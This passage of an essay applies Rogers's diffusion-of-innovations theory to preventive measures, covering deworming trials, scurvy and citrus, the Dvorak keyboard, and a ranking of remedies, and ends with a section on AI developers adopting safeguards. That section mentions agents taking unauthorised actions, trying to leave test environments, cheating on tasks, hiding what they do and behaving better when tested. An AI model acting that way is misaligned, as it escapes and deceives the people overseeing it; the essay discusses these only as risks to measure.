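The survey also measured intentions rather than purchases. Nearly all the Kenyan pupils who were asked said they would take deworming pills, but asking them made no difference to how many took them. Rogers describes a similar gap between approval and adoption in family planning. In surveys in countries such as India and Pakistan, at least 80 percent of parents of child-bearing age knew about contraceptives and approved of them, but only 15 to 20 percent had adopted them. He thought preventive innovations were especially prone to this gap, so a survey of intentions is a poor way to test whether they spread slowly.

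Solar power also has other benefits, such as a lower bill or protection from volatile fuel prices. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen suggest that the preventive benefit may feel immediate, because customers know from the first day that they are using renewable electricity. They also point to Finns' high environmental awareness.

A more basic problem is that everyone in the survey rated the same two offers. People who believed more strongly that solar power prevents harm were keener to adopt it, as anyone would expect, just as surgeons who believed in antisepsis were keener on carbolic acid. Rogers's claim is about differences between products, so testing it would have required comparing solar power with a product that people buy for some other reason.

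The finding is still useful for understanding customers' motives. A household's solar contract does almost nothing to protect that household from climate change, because the benefit is spread over the whole world. If customers like the preventive purpose anyway, some of them care about benefits to others or about feeling responsible, and the who-gains column understates their motives.

### Scurvy and the Dvorak keyboard

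Rogers also describes two cases of slow diffusion that don't fit a simple contrast between prevention and performance. One is lemon juice, which prevents and cures scurvy.

Scurvy was common and easy to see. It killed 100 of the 160 men who sailed with Vasco da Gama in 1497. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice every day to the sailors on the largest of his four ships, and most of them stayed healthy. By the halfway point of the voyage, 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died. In 1747 James Lind, a naval doctor, tried six treatments on sailors with scurvy, and those who ate oranges and lemons recovered within days. The navy adopted citrus juice in 1795, and Rogers dates the merchant fleet's adoption to 1865.

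Rogers admits that historians have no clear explanation for the navy's delay in adopting citrus. He mentions that other remedies had their own champions, that Captain Cook's reports didn't support citrus, and that Lind wasn't a prominent figure. He also says the navy accepted new ships and guns more readily. That would support the claim that preventive innovations spread more slowly, but he gives no dates for the ships and guns.

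Historians have since made the navy look less foolish. Lancaster probably never planned a comparison, and his ships may have differed in other ways. Lind tested only two men on each treatment. His long *Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) gives the trial a few pages and attributes the disease largely to damp air that blocked perspiration. He recommended preserving the juice for long voyages by heating it down to a syrup, which destroyed much of the vitamin C. A captain who followed this advice could reasonably have concluded that lemons didn't work.

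Rogers says that scurvy disappeared from the navy immediately after 1795, but lemon juice took several more years to reach the whole fleet. Historians disagree about whether the credit belongs to the naval doctor Gilbert Blane or to admirals who had been asking for lemons. In the nineteenth century the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on long polar expeditions.

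The revised history of scurvy resembles the history of antisepsis. The harm was common and the benefit came quickly, but rival treatments, a wrong theory and a poor version of the remedy made the evidence hard to interpret. Better trials would have helped, and the navy could have run them on any long voyage. The scurvy case therefore weakens the idea that prevention spreads slowly because the harm is rare or distant.

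The Dvorak keyboard is the opposite case, an innovation that promised better performance but failed to spread. August Dvorak designed it in 1932 to replace the standard layout, called QWERTY after its first six letters. He put the most common letters on the middle row, where typists do 70 percent of their typing on his layout, compared with 32 percent on QWERTY. Rogers calls its advantages overwhelming and says manufacturers, teachers and typists had too much invested in the old layout to change.

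The economists Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They traced the best-known evidence for the new layout to Dvorak's own research and to a wartime US Navy study in which he seems to have been involved. In a 1956 government test, typists needed about 100 hours of retraining to regain their old speed, and afterwards they improved less than colleagues who had extra practice on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have said the man who ran that test was biased. Most later estimates put the Dvorak layout's advantage at a few percent. Historians also doubt that Sholes, who invented QWERTY, meant to slow typists down. He wanted to stop the type bars from jamming.

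Refusing to retrain makes sense when the advantage is small. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5 percent faster. She saves three minutes in every hour of typing, so she needs 2,000 hours of typing to get the time back, or about two years at four hours a day. An employer who paid for the training would lose money if she left before then.

The keyboard still shows that a promise of better performance isn't enough for an innovation to spread. But if the gain was only a few percent, it is an example of low relative advantage, not of people irrationally ignoring a great improvement.

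### Ranking the remedies

This table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they speed adoption. Information comes last because there is fairly strong evidence that it does little by itself.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the price | Randomised trials of pills and nets in Kenya | The subsidy may have to continue for ever |
| Enforced rules on use | Road deaths in American states before and after belt laws | Rules that nobody enforces do little |
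| Making protection automatic | Differences between web hosting companies | The companies' customers may differ too |
| Ratings and labels | Car roofs much stronger than the law required | Manufacturers may have had other reasons |
| Adding a joint benefit | The fast spread of RLHF and HTTP/2 | Nobody has separated it from other causes |
| Information alone | Randomised trials in several countries found little or no effect | Campaigns may prepare the way for laws |

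Free supply has the best evidence because researchers set the price at random and the effects were very large. It is less clear that free supply would work on companies, which can usually afford a preventive product. Rogers describes an experiment in which farmers who received a free trial of a weed spray decided about a year sooner than others. A free trial helps most when users can see the product's benefit during the trial, and few preventive products allow this.

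How much laws help is debatable. Albarracin and colleagues rank legal and administrative sanctions as the weakest of the measures that change people's circumstances. The others, from weaker to stronger, are appeals to what others approve of, reminders, trustworthy institutions, information about what others do, social support, incentives and easier access. This ranking agrees with the Kenyan trials about price and access.

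Seat belt laws may work better than the average law because police can see an unbelted driver from the roadside, whereas nobody checks most flood policies after the mortgage begins. The review averages results over very different behaviours, so its ranking is a weak guide to a particular law with visible violations. For seat belts, the direct evidence from American states should count for more than the ranking.

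Joint benefits rank low only because nobody has tested them properly, and they may well be the most effective remedy on the list. To measure their effect, researchers would have to offer randomly chosen groups the same preventive product with or without an extra benefit, which would be cheap to do with software.

The evidence against relying on information is consistent. An odds ratio of 1.16 means that an educational campaign would raise the share of people who do something from 30 percent to about 33 percent. In the vaccination studies that Albarracin and colleagues cite, neither general information nor correcting misinformation increased uptake. Attempts to frighten people had small effects on average, and arguments about risk reduced condom use in one meta-analysis.

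The list omits disasters because nobody should cause a disaster in order to speed adoption. Rogers uses the term "cue-to-action" for an event that turns approval into action, such as a pregnancy scare that leads a woman to start using contraception. He says an agency can also create a cue, for instance by paying people to adopt. Flood insurance purchases surge after a flood, so multi-year policies would probably sell best in the months that follow.

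### Where AI differs

Millions of people decide whether to wear a seat belt, but only about a dozen companies decide how to train the most capable AI models. With nine developers, a single decision moves the adoption rate by 11 percentage points, so an adoption curve has little meaning. Having so few developers also makes some remedies easier, because a government can inspect nine companies much more closely than it can inspect drivers, and the companies can negotiate with one another.

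Because there are so few developers, each refusal is also more serious. A developer without safeguards may endanger everybody, whereas a driver without a belt mainly endangers himself and his passengers. An adoption rate of 90 percent, which is a success for seat belts, may therefore not be one for developers' safeguards. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and nine of them adopt a method that removes four-fifths of their risk. The total annual risk falls from about 10 percent to 2.8 percent, and the developer that refused accounts for more than a third of what remains.

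Alignment methods also change faster than seat belts or smoke alarms. The three-point belt of 1959 would still protect a driver today, whereas a safeguard tested on one model may fail on the next. Rogers uses the term "re-invention" for changes that users make to an innovation as they adopt it, and such changes are often useful. A national survey of American schools found that schools were less likely to drop educational innovations they had adapted.

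But re-invention can also leave nothing of an innovation but its name. Rogers cites research on four schools that adopted "differentiated staffing", a plan to give teachers different roles. For most staff it was little more than a word, and each school implemented it differently. In another national survey, 56 percent of schools that adopted certain educational innovations used only selected parts. Developers could likewise adopt safety cases and embedded evaluators only in name or in part. Counting the developers that say they use a method may therefore overstate how much protection it gives, as counting cars with seat belts did in the 1970s.

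The largest difference is that the worst case may leave nobody able to learn from it. Scurvy, wound infection and road deaths recurred for decades, so even slow institutions had many chances to notice what worked. Flood insurance sells best after a flood because most residents survive and can buy it.

Waiting for statistics on catastrophes wouldn't work even if the world survived them. Take a 1 percent yearly risk for each developer, purely as an illustration, and a method that halves it. The sample-size formula used earlier for the household device gives

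n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

developer-years in each group. If ten developers used the method and ten didn't, the comparison would take about 470 years. By then one would expect around 47 catastrophes in one group and 23 in the other. The methods would also have changed hundreds of times.

Evidence has to come from events that are more common and less harmful. Suppose agents take some minor unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and a new safeguard halves that rate. Detecting the difference requires about 47,000 sessions with the safeguard and as many without it. A developer whose agents complete a million sessions a day could collect them in under three hours. Tests can produce failures even faster, because researchers can deliberately put a model in situations where it is more likely to fail. Near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt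 to leave its test environment, add evidence from normal use.

Surgeons could judge a disinfectant by testing it on cultured bacteria because the same bacteria killed patients. It is less certain that minor and catastrophic AI failures have the same causes. Anthropic's experiment with tasks that allowed cheating suggests that they sometimes do, but a safeguard that stops careless agents might miss one that deliberately hides what it is doing. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

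Developers can check part of this by looking at whether safeguards that reduce minor failures also reduce somewhat worse ones. If a safeguard halves break-ins as well as minor unauthorised actions, there is more reason to expect it to help with something worse than a break-in. A safeguard that halves only the minor actions may have a good record in daily use, but that record is little evidence that it will prevent the catastrophe it is meant for.
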